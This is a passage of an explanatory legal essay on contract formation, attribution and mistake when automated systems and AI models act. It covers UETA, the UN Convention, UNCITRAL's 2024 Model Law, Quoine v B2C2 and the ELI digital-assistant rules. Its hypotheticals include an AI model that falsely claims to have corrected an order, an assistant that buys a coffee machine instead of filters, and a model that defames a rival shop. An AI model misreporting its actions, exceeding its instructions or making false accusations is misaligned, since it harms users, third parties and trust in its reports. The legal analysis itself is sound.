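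Section 14(2) also covers a customer who buys from a website. Her click can bind her if she was free to refuse and had reason to know that clicking would complete the purchase. Denning would have approved of that condition, since he objected to binding Thornton to ticket terms that Thornton had no real chance to refuse.

One obstacle was the idea that a contract needs an intention to be bound. No one at the shop intended to place this particular order, because no one knew the stock had fallen to 19. The Commissioners reply that the intention "flows from the programing and use of the machine". The shop decided to buy 100 kettles whenever fewer than 20 were left, and did not have to decide again each time. Someone who signs up for a monthly coffee delivery is in much the same position.

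The shop's intention can be found in both the programming and the use of the ordering program, but only in the use of a chat model. Suppose the shop replaces the program with a model, tells it to "keep popular items in stock" and connects it to the supplier's website. The model reads a forecast of a cold winter and orders 400 kettles. Nobody wrote a rule that leads to 400, and the shop did not program the model at all. It did let the model buy things from the supplier on its account, and the drafters' phrase is broad enough to include that. But an intention to let a system buy things is much vaguer than an intention to buy 100 kettles, so a court can learn much less from it about whether the shop wanted the order it got.

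Section 14(3) leaves the terms of the contract to ordinary contract law, while section 10 has special rules for certain mistakes. The drafters stress that UETA is not a general statute on contracts, so it is of limited use to the customer who lost $400 by relying on the 90-day reply. Section 9 makes it easy to attribute the reply to the shop, because it was an electronic record relating to a transaction. But section 14 is about forming contracts, so whether the reply bound the shop to 90 days depends on law outside the Act.

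By 2021, every state except New York had adopted UETA. Congress passed a parallel federal law in 2000, the Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act, or E-SIGN, which covers interstate and foreign commerce and defines an electronic agent in nearly the same words. Under its section 101(h), no one can deny effect to a contract solely because electronic agents took part in making it, so long as an agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". E-SIGN doesn't explain how to establish that attribution. In most states a court can turn to section 9 of UETA, but a New York court has to rely on its own state's law.

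### Automated message systems

If the kettle supplier is in another country, the United Nations Convention on the Use of Electronic Communications in International Contracts (2005) may apply. UNCITRAL explains that the Convention covers dealings between parties whose places of business are in different states, and excludes contracts for personal, family or household purposes. It could therefore apply to the shop's order for 100 kettles, but not to a customer's purchase of one.

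The Convention calls the ordering program an *automated message system*. The definition in article 4(g) closely resembles UETA's, but specifies that no natural person reviews or intervenes each time the system starts an action or produces a response. The program would still meet this definition if an employee looked through the orders once a month. Article 12 bars anyone from denying the validity of a contract on the sole ground that no natural person reviewed each of the system's actions or the resulting contract. The contract could still fail on other grounds, for example if the kettles were stolen or the parties never agreed on a price, just as a contract made by post could.

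Under article 11 of the Convention, goods on a website are normally only an invitation to customers to make offers, even if the site takes orders automatically. Denning, by contrast, had treated a machine standing ready for business as an offer to the public. According to UNCITRAL's *Legal aspects of electronic commerce* (2006), an explanatory note on the Convention, the worry was that a seller with limited stock might otherwise have to fill orders from an unlimited number of buyers. A shop with 100 kettles might receive 5,000 orders overnight, a problem that a car park avoids by closing its barrier when it is full.

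### Why the program is not a sales agent

Article 12 prevents one objection to the kettle contract but does not identify whose contract it is. The Convention has no equivalent of UETA's section 9, so the answer is in the explanatory note instead. UNCITRAL had used "electronic agent" for convenience while preparing an earlier model law on electronic commerce in the 1990s. However, it considered the comparison with a sales agent inappropriate because general principles of agency law, such as those that limit liability as a result of an agent's faulty behaviour, could not apply to these systems.

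One difficulty, which the note does not spell out, is that a program cannot compensate anyone, unlike a human agent who exceeds her authority. If the ordering program orders 1,000 kettles and the shop may disown the order, the supplier has no one else to claim against. The shop would keep the savings from automation, while the people who deal with the shop would bear the cost of the program's errors.

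UNCITRAL took the view that the person or company on whose behalf a computer was programmed should ultimately be responsible for any message the computer generates. UNCITRAL also noted that article 12 of the UN Convention does not allow a computer to have rights and obligations, and that automatic messages should count as originating from the legal entity on whose behalf the system operates.

This is a firmer rule than UETA's, and perhaps too firm if "any message" includes one that nobody could have expected and that the recipient knew was a mistake. The note also moves from the person for whom someone *programmed* the system to the person for whom it is *operated*. In 2006 this would rarely have mattered. A company with an ordering program had usually commissioned it, or at least chosen its rules. A company that rents a chat model has done neither, but the company still operates the model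 for its own purposes, so the later wording is the more durable one. (The note repeats, almost word for word, UETA's prediction about programs that learn and write their own instructions, but it suggests no rule for them.)

The Convention took effect in 2013 and had 21 parties on 1 September 2026, according to UNCITRAL (2026). They include Singapore, Russia, the Philippines and Thailand, but not the United States or any member of the European Union. The newest is Iran, where the Convention has applied since May 2026 (UNCITRAL, 2026). Ten more countries, including China and South Korea, have signed without ratifying. Russia applies the Convention only when the parties to a contract have agreed to it, so the count of 21 somewhat overstates its reach. Countries can also adopt the rules without joining. By 2024, more than 30 states had enacted the Convention's substantive provisions, according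 to UNCITRAL, although it was in force in only 18.

### From programmed systems to systems in use

UNCITRAL's Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in 2024, is meant for a time when parties to a contract often use software that somebody else designed and runs. Article 1 defines an automated system as a computer system that can carry out actions without the necessary review or intervention of a natural person. UNCITRAL added the word "necessary" so that human oversight alone would not exclude a system from the law. A shop that reads a sample of its chat model's conversations is therefore still using an automated system.

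Article 1 also extends the law to non-deterministic systems, whose output in a particular case may be predictable only within a range of probabilities. UNCITRAL associates these systems mainly with AI, which it describes as pursuing predefined objectives rather than simply performing predefined actions. It can be hard to say whether a particular chat model counts as deterministic, but the attribution rule is the same either way.

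Under Article 7, if the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing the system's actions, that procedure applies between them. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. The court identifies this person objectively, by looking for whoever has the strongest link to the action, and need not find out what they were thinking when they used the system. It can consider who deployed the system, who controlled it and who benefited, as well as the nature and purpose of the contract and the customs of the trade or the parties' earlier practice.

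These factors are most useful when several companies share a system. Suppose the shop sells kettles through an online marketplace, whose software sets the price each hour within a range the shop chose. The software offers a customer a kettle for $22. The marketplace deployed the software and controls most of its operation. But the shop chose the range, the sale is between the shop and the customer, and the shop gets most of the $22, so the offer is probably the shop's. If both the shop and the customer have accepted marketplace rules on whose offer it is, those rules apply instead.

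The factors have no fixed weights, so a harder case could go either way. If the marketplace ignored the shop's range and set a price of $2 to attract new users, control and much of the benefit would point to the marketplace, while the nature of the contract would still point to the shop. This uncertainty arises because the rule no longer assumes that the party using the software arranged its programming. Article 7 refers to *use* where UETA referred to "programing and use", and use is the part of that phrase that still makes sense for a rented model.

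### Attribution without liability

Under article 7(4), attributing an action to someone does not decide its legal consequences. UNCITRAL describes attribution as ordinarily a preliminary step, after which other law determines who must perform or pay. If a court attributes the $22 offer to the shop, the shop may have to deliver the kettle, but it may then have a claim against the marketplace for setting the wrong price.

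This restraint had a practical reason. UNCITRAL's 1996 model law on electronic commerce had combined the two matters. Some of its provisions entitled a recipient to treat a message as the apparent sender's even when an unauthorised person had sent it, so the apparent sender bore the risk of impostors. In a note on combining its texts, UNCITRAL's secretariat (2026) reports that countries have not widely enacted several of those provisions, and suggests that this may be because they affect how risk is allocated. A country can accept that a machine's message belongs to its user without changing its own law on mistakes, damages or consumer protection.

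Separating attribution from liability also makes it easier to attribute unexpected messages. If the shop were automatically liable for every offer attributed to it, a judge who thought it unfair to make the shop deliver 400 kettles for $1 each might feel pressure to find that the offer was not the shop's. Under the Model Law, the judge can attribute the offer to the shop and then ask whether the shop has a defence. Article 8, an optional provision, may supply one.

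Under Article 10, unless the law provides otherwise, a party cannot escape the consequences of breaking a legal rule solely because it used an automated system. If the shop promises to deliver a customer's kettle by Friday and its scheduling program cancels the delivery, the shop has broken its contract and cannot use the program as an excuse. The same applies if the chat model collects customers' personal data in a way that privacy law forbids. UNCITRAL first considered requiring whoever operates a system to make sure it complies with the law. It dropped this idea because the operator may be a third party and the Model Law is about the parties to the contract.

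Article 10 complements article 5, which keeps the Convention's rule that automation alone does not invalidate a contract. Together, they prevent the shop from using automation to deny that it made a promise or to excuse itself for breaking one. But article 10 creates no new duties, so it would not require the shop to give accurate answers about returns unless another rule of law already did.

UNCITRAL's model laws take effect only when countries enact them, and there is little sign yet of how widely countries will adopt this one. UNCITRAL's September 2026 overview of which countries have enacted its model laws has no column for it. The Commonwealth may offer one route to adoption. It has published a model statute intended to help its members adopt UNCITRAL's newer model laws, as Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes, though that statute also has no legal force until a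 parliament passes it.

### Whether the rules were needed

Some of the best evidence that these provisions are redundant comes from their drafters. The Commissioners say that if all three of their purchase orders were on paper, other law would already treat them as the person's own. In the explanatory note on article 12, UNCITRAL says the general rules of contract law did not seem to need changing, but that a provision would still be useful. Thornton and Bockhorst both won their cases without such a provision. Mik's argument about how each party's conduct reasonably appears leads to the same conclusion.

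The objection is persuasive when a customer buys from a website. The shop's website appears to be selling kettles, the customer relies on that appearance, and an ordinary court would find a contract. The objection is less persuasive when both sides are machines. If the shop's program and the supplier's computer exchange messages that nobody reads, no person is relying on how the other side appears. A court could ask what a reasonable person reading the messages would have thought, and most courts probably would. But a supplier who regretted a low price could reasonably have argued that there was no contract because nobody had read the messages. Section 14(1) and article 12 rule out that argument.

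There is also a case for having the same rule in different countries. Kerstin Kern, an independent researcher writing about automated supply chains, argues in *From Code to Consent* that differing national rules make it harder to use AI in cross-border trade. Kern also finds that UNCITRAL's earlier texts do not adequately address AI's autonomy, and presents the 2024 Model Law as a way to fill the gap. But the benefit depends on countries adopting the same text, and the largest trading economies have so far not joined the Convention.

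The attribution rules are the least redundant part, though they looked the most obvious in 1999. The reasoning in Bockhorst depended on human errors, and there may be none when a chat model gives a wrong answer. Article 7 requires only that somebody used the system, so it can lead to the same result without a human error.

### People outside the transaction

A more serious limitation is that the provisions cover only certain kinds of dealing. UETA applies to records that relate to a *transaction*, meaning actions between two or more persons that concern business, commercial or governmental affairs. It also applies only between parties who have agreed to deal electronically, though a court can infer this agreement from the circumstances. The Convention and the Model Law are about contracts.

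Many consequential statements harm people who have no dealings with the business that uses the software. Suppose the shop's chat model tells a customer that a rival shop sells stolen kettles. The rival has made no contract with the shop and has not agreed to deal with it electronically, so none of these laws settles its complaint. The same is true of someone whose name appears next to "fraud" in a search suggestion. Any remedy for either would come from defamation law.

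UNCITRAL says the principles behind the Model Law may still offer guidance on obligations outside contracts. In a May 2026 note, its secretariat went further and suggested that the attribution rule could become a default rule for messages generated by automated systems, within a single text covering commercial activities and trade-related services. Such a rule might make it easier for the rival to attribute the accusation to the shop, but it would not establish that the shop was at fault or that a court should award damages.

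Government letters are another difficult case. In Pintarich v. Deputy Commissioner of Taxation (Australia, 2018), a man who owed tax and interest received a letter from the tax office in December 2014. The letter said that the office would accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43, including interest, by the end of January. He paid. The tax office then told him that the letter was a mistake and that he still owed interest. An official had entered information into a computer system, which generated the letter from a template, and the official had not checked the letter before it went out.

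Tax officials had the legal power to cancel the interest, so the case depended on whether the letter recorded a decision to do so. The Federal Court of Australia held, by two to one, that it did not. The majority reasoned that a decision requires a mental process of reaching a conclusion as well as some outward expression of it. The letter met the second requirement, but the official had never concluded that the taxpayer should be let off the interest.

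This decision is in tension with Bockhorst. In each case people put information into a computer, and it produced a document that favoured someone, which nobody in charge had intended. The insurer was bound by its document, but the tax office was not. The difference can reasonably be defended, because an insurer can give away its own money, whereas officials have only the powers that a statute gives them, and courts are wary of letting a clerical slip cancel a tax debt. The majority instead relied on the absence of a human mental process, an argument that UETA and the Convention prevent a party from using against a contract.

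Justice Duncan Kerr, who dissented, thought the majority's test would fail as automated decisions became more common. He also objected to letting an official disown an apparent decision because the official had privately been thinking something else. His argument about automation was the stronger one. If a program produces a letter with no official involved, there is no mental process, so under the majority's test the letter could never be a decision, even if it was correct, and the agency could disown it if it regretted sending it.

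Australia had put the Convention's rule on automated contracts into its legislation in 2011, without joining the Convention. The rule did not help Pintarich, because cancelling interest on a tax debt is not a contract. Some other Australian statutes do cover automated government decisions. The Migration Act, for example, lets the minister arrange for a computer program to make certain decisions and treats them as the minister's own. This attribution rule is much like article 7, but such a rule applies only where parliament has included one.

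## Input errors, system errors and unexpected outputs

A person can accept that a message was theirs and still say it was a mistake. The law of mistake developed long before computers, among people who could notice that something looked odd and ask about it. A sales clerk who gets an order for 1,000 widgets from a customer who always buys 100 will probably telephone to check. An ordering program will usually accept the order at once, and the widgets may be on a lorry before anyone looks at the order.

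The law's response depends on where the mistake came from. An *input error* is a mistake a person makes while entering data into another party's automated system, such as typing an extra zero. A *system error* is a mistake the automated system produces. An *unexpected output* is an output the system's user could not reasonably have foreseen, even if the system was working as designed. UETA and the UN Convention have special rules for input errors but leave nearly everything else to general law.

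### An extra zero

Suppose a buyer wants 100 widgets at $10 each, types 1,000 into the supplier's website and sends the order. If UETA governs the sale, the buyer may be able to avoid the order under section 10(2). If the supplier is in another country and the Convention applies, article 14 covers the mistake.

| | UETA, section 10(2) | Convention, article 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose error | An individual's, in dealing with another person's electronic agent | A natural person's, in dealing with another party's automated message system |
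| Who may invoke the rule | The individual | That person, or the party they were acting for |
| Condition about the system | It gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error | It gave no opportunity to correct the error |
| What falls away | The effect of the electronic record | The portion containing the error |
| Notice | Promptly on learning of the error, adding that they did not intend to be bound | As soon as possible after learning of the error, indicating that they made one |
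| Return | Reasonable steps to return the goods, or to destroy them if told to | No express duty |
| Benefit | None used or received | No material benefit used or received |
| Consumer purchases | Covered | Excluded |
| Contracting out | Not possible | Possible |

Suppose first that the website shows a confirmation screen with "1,000 widgets, total $10,000" above a button, which the buyer clicks without reading. Neither rule applies, because the buyer had a chance to correct the number. The buyer can still invoke the general law of mistake. Roughly, US law lets a party out of a contract for its own mistake if it did not bear the risk of that mistake and the other side had reason to know of it. A buyer whose last 20 orders were all for 100 can argue that the supplier had reason to know, but the supplier can answer that it displayed the total and the buyer approved it.

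Now suppose there is no such screen. The buyer clicks "Order", the program accepts, and 1,000 widgets arrive a week later. Under UETA, the buyer must promptly tell the supplier about the error, say they did not intend to be bound, and follow any reasonable instructions for sending the widgets back. The buyer can then avoid the whole order, including the 100 widgets they wanted. They cannot insist on keeping 100 and returning 900, because a buyer who benefits from the widgets by using any of them cannot avoid the order.

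The Convention looks more precise, since the buyer withdraws only the portion containing the error. Here that portion is the quantity, and an order with no quantity is usually too indefinite to form a contract. According to the explanatory note in UNCITRAL's *United Nations Convention on the Use of Electronic Communications in International Contracts* (2007), the whole message may then fail. The difference matters more for minor terms. If the buyer's only error was choosing blue boxes instead of white, withdrawing the colour could leave the rest of the order intact.

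Neither rule lets the buyer correct an order for 1,000 to 100. UNCITRAL considered a right to correct errors and rejected it, partly because of the cost to people who run automated systems and partly because the law gives no such right to someone who makes a mistake on paper. Such a right would also have required the supplier to keep its original offer open while the buyer sent a corrected order.

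The bar on benefits is stricter than it first appears. Delivery alone presumably isn't a benefit, since otherwise UETA's duty to return goods would never apply. But a buyer who downloads a market report by mistake has had access to its contents, and deleting the file does not undo that. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws also thought that a buyer could not avoid the order if the goods changed in value before the first opportunity to return them. If the price of widgets falls by a fifth on the day they arrive, the buyer may have to keep all 1,000. This is hard on honest buyers, but it stops dishonest ones from falsely claiming a typing error when prices fall.

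When an employee types the extra zero, article 14 expressly gives the right to the employer. Section 10(2) mentions only the individual, but a court would probably let the employer use it too, because the employee is not personally bound by the contract. The supplier cannot use either rule if it types the wrong price into its own website, because it is not dealing with anyone else's system.

Finally, suppose the supplier's terms say "all orders are final". Under UETA, that clause cannot take away the buyer's right. The Commissioners saw no reason to let a seller contract out of the rule when it could instead give buyers a chance to correct errors. The Convention lets the parties exclude any of its provisions, so the clause might work there. The Convention doesn't cover consumer purchases, which made it easier for its drafters to leave such matters to the parties.

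### Why the risk falls on whoever deploys the machine

Only the supplier can change the website, and it can protect every customer by adding a confirmation screen once. Both sets of drafters wanted to give suppliers a reason to do this. UNCITRAL also considered requiring it. Some countries already did, with penalties that ranged from fines to a right for the customer to cancel, but UNCITRAL did not think the Convention could supply a complete system of sanctions. UNCITRAL instead gave the person who made the error a remedy.

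The other reason is that some legal systems require a person who wants to escape the consequences of a mistake to show that the other side knew, or ought to have known, about it. That is feasible when two people have been talking, but UNCITRAL thought it almost impossible when the other side is an automated process. Under article 14, the buyer does not have to show what anyone at the supplier knew.

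These are good reasons, but a supplier benefits under the rules from having a confirmation screen whether or not anybody reads it. Someone who shops online every day may click through a dozen a week without reading the numbers. UETA and the Convention require an opportunity to correct errors, but a supplier can provide one without reducing errors much.

### A chance to correct in a conversation

Suppose the supplier replaces its order form with a chat model, and the buyer writes "1000 widgets please". The model could reply with the order details (1,000 widgets at $10 each, $10,000 in total) and a request to confirm. The Commissioners similarly suggested that a program might send back a confirmation that the individual must accept before the transaction is complete. A conversation suits this quite well, provided the model waits for the buyer's answer before placing the order.

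An ordinary website usually uses the same stored data for the confirmation screen and the order, but a chat model may write its summary and its instruction to the ordering software separately, so the two may not match. If the summary gives 100 and the instruction gives 1,000, the buyer has approved a different order from the one placed. It is safer to have ordinary code generate the summary from the order itself and display it with a confirmation button.

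The supplier would also have to decide what counts as approval. A buyer who replies "great, do they come in blue?" has not clearly approved anything. If the buyer writes "sorry, I meant 100" a minute later, someone has to make sure that the correction is applied to the order. If the model outputs "I've changed that for you" without changing anything, the buyer has had no opportunity to correct the error.

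It may be hard to say whether there was an input error. UNCITRAL describes input errors as typically unintentional keystrokes, such as pressing "Enter" too soon. Suppose the buyer writes "ten of the usual", meaning ten boxes of ten widgets, and the model orders ten times the buyer's usual order of 100. A court might call this an error in entering data, but the buyer typed what they intended to type, so it looks more like a misunderstanding, which general contract law would have to resolve. If the buyer wrote "a hundred" and the model ordered 1,000, the error was entirely in the system. The buyer then has little need of a special rule, because they never asked for or agreed to buy 1,000 widgets.

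A chat model could do better than a confirmation screen by pointing out, as the sales clerk would have, that the buyer has never ordered more than 100. Neither UETA nor the Convention requires such a warning.

### When the system makes the mistake

Section 10(1) of UETA deals with one kind of system error. It applies when the parties have agreed on a security procedure for detecting changes and errors. If one party follows the procedure and the other does not, and the procedure would have caught the problem, the party who followed it can avoid the effect of the faulty record. Suppose a shop and a supplier agree that the supplier's computer will repeat every order back before accepting it. A fault turns 100 into 1,000 on the way, and the supplier's computer skips that step. The shop can avoid the order, whether a person or a machine caused the error, because the supplier was in the best position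 to catch it.

Without such a procedure, the parties have to rely on their contract and the general law of mistake. The Convention leaves system errors to national law too. UNCITRAL's general rule is that whoever a system operates for is responsible for its messages. In UNCITRAL's earlier work, some participants had argued for softening this rule when that person could not reasonably have anticipated the messages. Much might depend on how much control the person had over the software. UNCITRAL decided that it was too early for a uniform rule and that the courts should be allowed to develop one.

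### Quoine v. B2C2

The best-known attempt so far is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and placed most of the standing offers to buy and sell there itself, using a program that copied prices from other exchanges. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update the program, which could no longer get outside prices and stopped placing new offers for trades between bitcoin and ether. Over the next six days other traders used up nearly all the old offers.

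Two traders on the exchange had borrowed ether from Quoine. With so few prices left, Quoine's system calculated that they might not be able to repay, and it automatically placed orders on their behalf to buy ether at the best price available. That price came from B2C2, a trading company whose software also ran unattended. Maxime Boonen, one of its directors, had written the software to base its prices on the available orders, with a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether if too few were available. The going rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades on the night of 19 April, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,093 bitcoin. At the going rate, it would have received about 12.

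Boonen saw the trades the next morning and sent Quoine an email with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Quoine cancelled the trades. B2C2 sued, and Quoine argued that the two traders had bought under a mistake and that the contracts therefore had no effect.

In Singapore, one side's mistake about a fundamental term makes a contract void if the other side actually knew of the mistake. A court can also set the contract aside if the other side did not know but ought to have known, and behaved unconscionably. Nobody at B2C2 knew about any of the trades until they were over, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge to examine, and at what time.

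Both sides had used deterministic programs, which do only what someone has programmed them to do. Four of the five judges in the Singapore Court of Appeal therefore considered what the programmer, Boonen, knew when he wrote the software, and anything that he or whoever was running it learned before the trades took place. They asked whether he had known, or ought to have known, that his offer "would only ever be accepted by a party operating under a mistake", and had written the software to exploit this.

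Boonen had not foreseen these trades when he set the fallback price, and his email showed only what he realised after the contracts were made. He first set the price very high, then cut it to 50 bitcoin and later to 10. The trial judge accepted that he wanted mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unforeseen happened. To foresee these trades, he would have had to predict a forgotten password update, a shortage of orders and a forced purchase by traders he had never thought about.

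The majority also held that the traders had made the wrong kind of mistake. The majority relied on Smith v. Hughes, an English case of 1871 about a racehorse trainer who bought new oats believing that they were old. A seller may keep quiet about such a false belief unless the seller knows that the buyer thinks the contract promises old oats. In the majority's view, the two traders were mistaken about whether Quoine's platform would work properly, not about a term of their contracts, because both programs had arrived at the price as designed.

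Quoine asked the judges to imagine the parties meeting on a trading floor just before the deal and to consider what they would have known. The majority called this artificial. The parties had chosen to trade through programs without reserving a right to review each trade first, and the court would not add one.

Jonathan Mance, who dissented, thought any human looking at the trades would have seen that something had gone badly wrong, and that no one had noticed only because of the hour. He thought a court could also consider what happened afterwards, since it may be unconscionable to insist on keeping the benefit of a mistake after discovering it. He believed honourable and reasonable traders would find such principles self-evident.

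Mance's approach seems better for errors this large. A human trader offered 10 bitcoin for one ether that night would have known something was wrong, and the law does not generally let people accept an offer they know to be a mistake. On the majority's view, the same trader may be better off leaving the trade to software. Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik, whose criticism of the trial judgment the court quotes, thought it unrealistic to attribute knowledge of a future mistake to a past programmer. The majority answered that the programmer need only have known of the type of mistake. That helps, but it still favours a programmer who never considers why anyone would accept an absurd price, unless a court finds that he should have.

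The result is easier to defend than the reasoning. Quoine caused the breakdown, and its user agreement said that completed trades were irreversible. It had posted a notice on its website reserving the right to cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the judges agreed that the notice was not part of the contract. B2C2 was entitled to the proceeds from Quoine, so the loss fell, at least initially, on Quoine, which had forgotten to update its program. Reversing trades can also harm outsiders. By the time Quoine acted, B2C2's software had resold nearly a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges, though nobody argued in court that this should prevent a reversal.

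A court could not easily apply the majority's test to a chat model that set its own prices, because the engineers who trained the model may know nothing about the trade and nobody wrote a rule that produced the price. But the test also covers what the person running the program learns before the contract is made. A shop that heard at noon that its model was collecting absurd payments, and let it run all afternoon, could not easily claim that it didn't know.

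### A $400 item for $4

UNCITRAL returned to the question in its Model Law on Automated Contracting. Its drafters mostly thought that existing law could deal with unexpected outputs, and feared that a special rule might interfere with national law and trade practice. They therefore made article 8, which contains such a rule, optional for each country.

The article starts from the principle that whoever uses an automated system bears the risk of its output. It then makes an exception. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the other party cannot rely on the system's action if two conditions hold:

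1. The party who used the system could not reasonably have expected the action.
2. The other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the first party did not expect it.

Suppose a shop's selling program matches the prices of rival shops. One night it reads a rival's monthly instalment of $4 as the full price of a $400 coffee machine. It lists the machine at $4 and by morning has accepted orders from 60 customers.

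The first condition is objective, so it does not matter what the shop's manager actually expected. UNCITRAL suggests looking at the type of transaction, the habits of the trade and any information the shop had about how the system worked. If the program had never done anything like this before, the shop probably meets the condition. If the program had misread an instalment last month, or its maker had warned of the problem, the shop could have expected the error and should have set a minimum price.

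With a chat model, whether the shop meets the first condition depends on how generally a court describes the "action". If the action is getting *some* price wrong, the shop would never meet the condition, because anyone who uses such a model can expect that to happen eventually. But hardly anyone could have predicted this price for this machine, so the shop would nearly always meet the condition if the court described the action that narrowly. UNCITRAL refers to the circumstances of "the particular action", which favours the narrow reading. The outcome would then depend mostly on the second condition.

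That condition has to be applied to each customer separately. Someone who followed a link headed "pricing error, be quick" knew that the shop had not meant to charge $4. Someone who ordered 30 machines ought to have known. But if the shop was holding a clearance sale and had sold toasters for $5 the same evening, a customer who bought one coffee machine may have thought the price was a bargain. That customer can hold the shop to the price, as far as article 8 is concerned. If the program had listed the machine at $300, every customer could do the same, because none would have had reason to suspect an error.

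This seems a sensible way to divide the risk. The shop can escape the error that everyone could see but must accept the smaller one, which gives it a reason to monitor its program. Article 8 also covers programming errors, transmission faults and outside interference, but not a person's input errors. The ordinary law of mistake still applies, so the shop might have another defence against the customer at the clearance sale.

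It is less clear that article 8 would have changed the result in Quoine. The two traders could hardly have expected to pay 250 times the market rate, but a court would still have to decide what B2C2 should have known while its staff were asleep. The second condition covers what a reasonable person "in the same situation" would have known. Mance would presumably ask what that person would have known on seeing the price, while the majority might ask what they would have known in Boonen's position on the day he wrote the software. UNCITRAL considered a rule for establishing the state of mind of someone who acts through a machine, based on the system's design and the circumstances in which it was put into operation, but left the matter to judges.

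### When the buyer's assistant gets it wrong

So far the individual has been dealing with a seller's automated system, but buyers increasingly use such systems too. Suppose a customer tells her AI assistant to buy paper filters for her coffee machine, and the assistant buys another coffee machine for $400. The shop's website showed the item and price on a confirmation screen, and the assistant clicked "Confirm".

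Section 10(2) of UETA is a poor fit. The customer typed exactly what she meant, and her own assistant made the error. Even if the assistant counted as the electronic agent of "another person", the company that supplies it, the rule would let her avoid only a record which that company received, and the shop received the order. Article 14 of the Convention would not help either, because it excludes consumer purchases and requires an error by a natural person.

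Even if the customer had made the mistake herself, by asking her assistant for 100 packets when she meant 10, she would have made it when instructing the assistant, not when dealing with the shop. The shop did offer a chance to correct the order, but only to the assistant, which had no way of knowing that 100 was wrong. The reasoning behind the input-error rules therefore applies to the assistant's supplier rather than the shop, because the supplier could have arranged for the assistant to ask her before spending the money.

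The order would count as hers under the general rules, because she used the assistant to shop. Article 8 of the Model Law would not help her, at least if the order was for only one machine. She could not have expected the purchase, but the shop had no reason to suspect that anything was wrong, since people buy coffee machines from it every day.

In 2025 the European Law Institute, which drafts model rules for Europe, adopted a set on "digital assistants" for consumers that includes a rule more generous to the customer. According to its *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II*, article 22 limits the attribution of an assistant's actions to the consumer if the assistant deviates from reasonable expectations, whether through malfunction or overreach. An assistant that buys a coffee machine when its user asked for filters has surely done so. As described there, the test depends on how the assistant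 behaved, whereas article 8 also depends on what the shop knew or should have known.

The shop may feel unfairly treated. It sold a working coffee machine at the advertised price to a buyer who gave no sign of a mistake, yet it may have to undo the sale because of software it neither chose nor controlled. Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, raised this concern about fairness to traders at the European Law Institute's event. She also doubted whether the rules, which treat assistants as tools, really differ from a theory that treats them as agents.

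She has a point. Article 22 works much like the limits on a human agent's authority. But agency law also protects outsiders through apparent authority, and if article 22 gives traders no similar protection, it puts more risk on the shop than agency law would. The shop may be able to claim against the assistant's supplier, because the European Law Institute's *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts* also cover the supplier's liability to third parties. That would put the cost on the company best able to prevent the error. These are only model rules, though, so a customer cannot rely on them in court until a legislature enacts them.

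### Terms that businesses could agree in advance

Companies can set their own contract terms without waiting for legislation. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains terms that two businesses could put into a long-term agreement, or an online marketplace into its rules. The May 2026 version was a working draft that the European Law Institute had not yet approved.

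By default, the draft makes each party bear the legal effects of what its own system does. The parties can make an exception for an "unexpected outcome", using one of three definitions. Suppose a shop and a kettle supplier agree that the shop's program may buy up to 500 kettles a month for resale. The shop sets its own limit of 150 in the program, but the program orders 400.

- Under the first definition, an outcome is unexpected if it falls outside the parameters or purposes in the contract. The order for 400 is within the agreed 500, so the shop is bound.
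- Under the second, an outcome is unexpected if the parties could not reasonably have expected it, given the kind of system and its purposes. The answer might depend on how much the shop usually sells.
- Under the third, an outcome is unexpected if it departs from the parameters or objectives that the user set in accordance with the contract. The program broke the shop's own limit of 150, so the shop can escape.

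The third definition suits a shop that doesn't trust its software, but the supplier can't see the limit and may have packed the kettles before it hears of the problem. A careful supplier would want the first definition. None of the definitions requires that the supplier knew or should have known about the error, so a business that signs such a term could lose a contract that article 8 would have let it keep.

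The parties also choose what happens after an unexpected outcome, and the draft offers four options. Under the simplest, the shop is not bound and need not give prompt notice. That is risky for the supplier, since the shop could wait to see whether the price of kettles rose before deciding to object. Another option lets the shop object promptly and ask for a joint review, but the order stops being binding only if the supplier agrees. A third requires prompt notice and lets the shop accept the outcome if it wishes. The fourth also requires prompt notice, and the shop remains bound if it fails to give it. This last option is probably the fairest to a supplier that has to decide whether to send the goods.

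The parties can also list the systems each may use. Under one version of the draft, if the shop switches to an unlisted chat model, the shop bears the effects of whatever the model does and must compensate the supplier for any resulting loss. The parties can add that the shop may not then argue that the outcome was unexpected.

None of this would help the customer with two coffee machines. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner wrote the terms for businesses, and say that consumer contracts would need different ones because of the law on unfair terms. The European Law Institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants* describes a wider project, planned to run until November 2026, that includes consumer transactions. Until such terms or rules are in force, her best option may be to return the second machine under the shop's ordinary returns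 policy, if she notices it in time.

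## Autocomplete: responsibility for suggested words

If a search box suggests "fraud" beside someone's name, that person has to rely on defamation law. That law developed around people who wrote or printed accusations, but nobody at the search company wrote this one.

Suggestions in an email program differ from search suggestions because nobody else sees them until a writer accepts and sends them. Disputes over email suggestions are therefore mostly about the writer's responsibility, while disputes over search suggestions are about the responsibility of the company that displays them.

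### "Scientology" and "fraud"

In May 2010 a German businessman, whom the courts call R.S., found that Google offered to complete his name with "Scientology" and "Betrug" (fraud). His company sold food supplements and cosmetics online. He said that he had no connection with Scientology, that nobody had ever investigated him for fraud, and that no search result linked him to either. He and the company sued to stop the suggestions, and he also asked for compensation.

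Two courts in Cologne rejected the claim. The appeal court thought a sensible user would take the suggestions to mean only that other people had searched for those words, or that the words appeared in the linked pages. Because that was true, the court reasoned, R.S. had to tolerate the suggestions.

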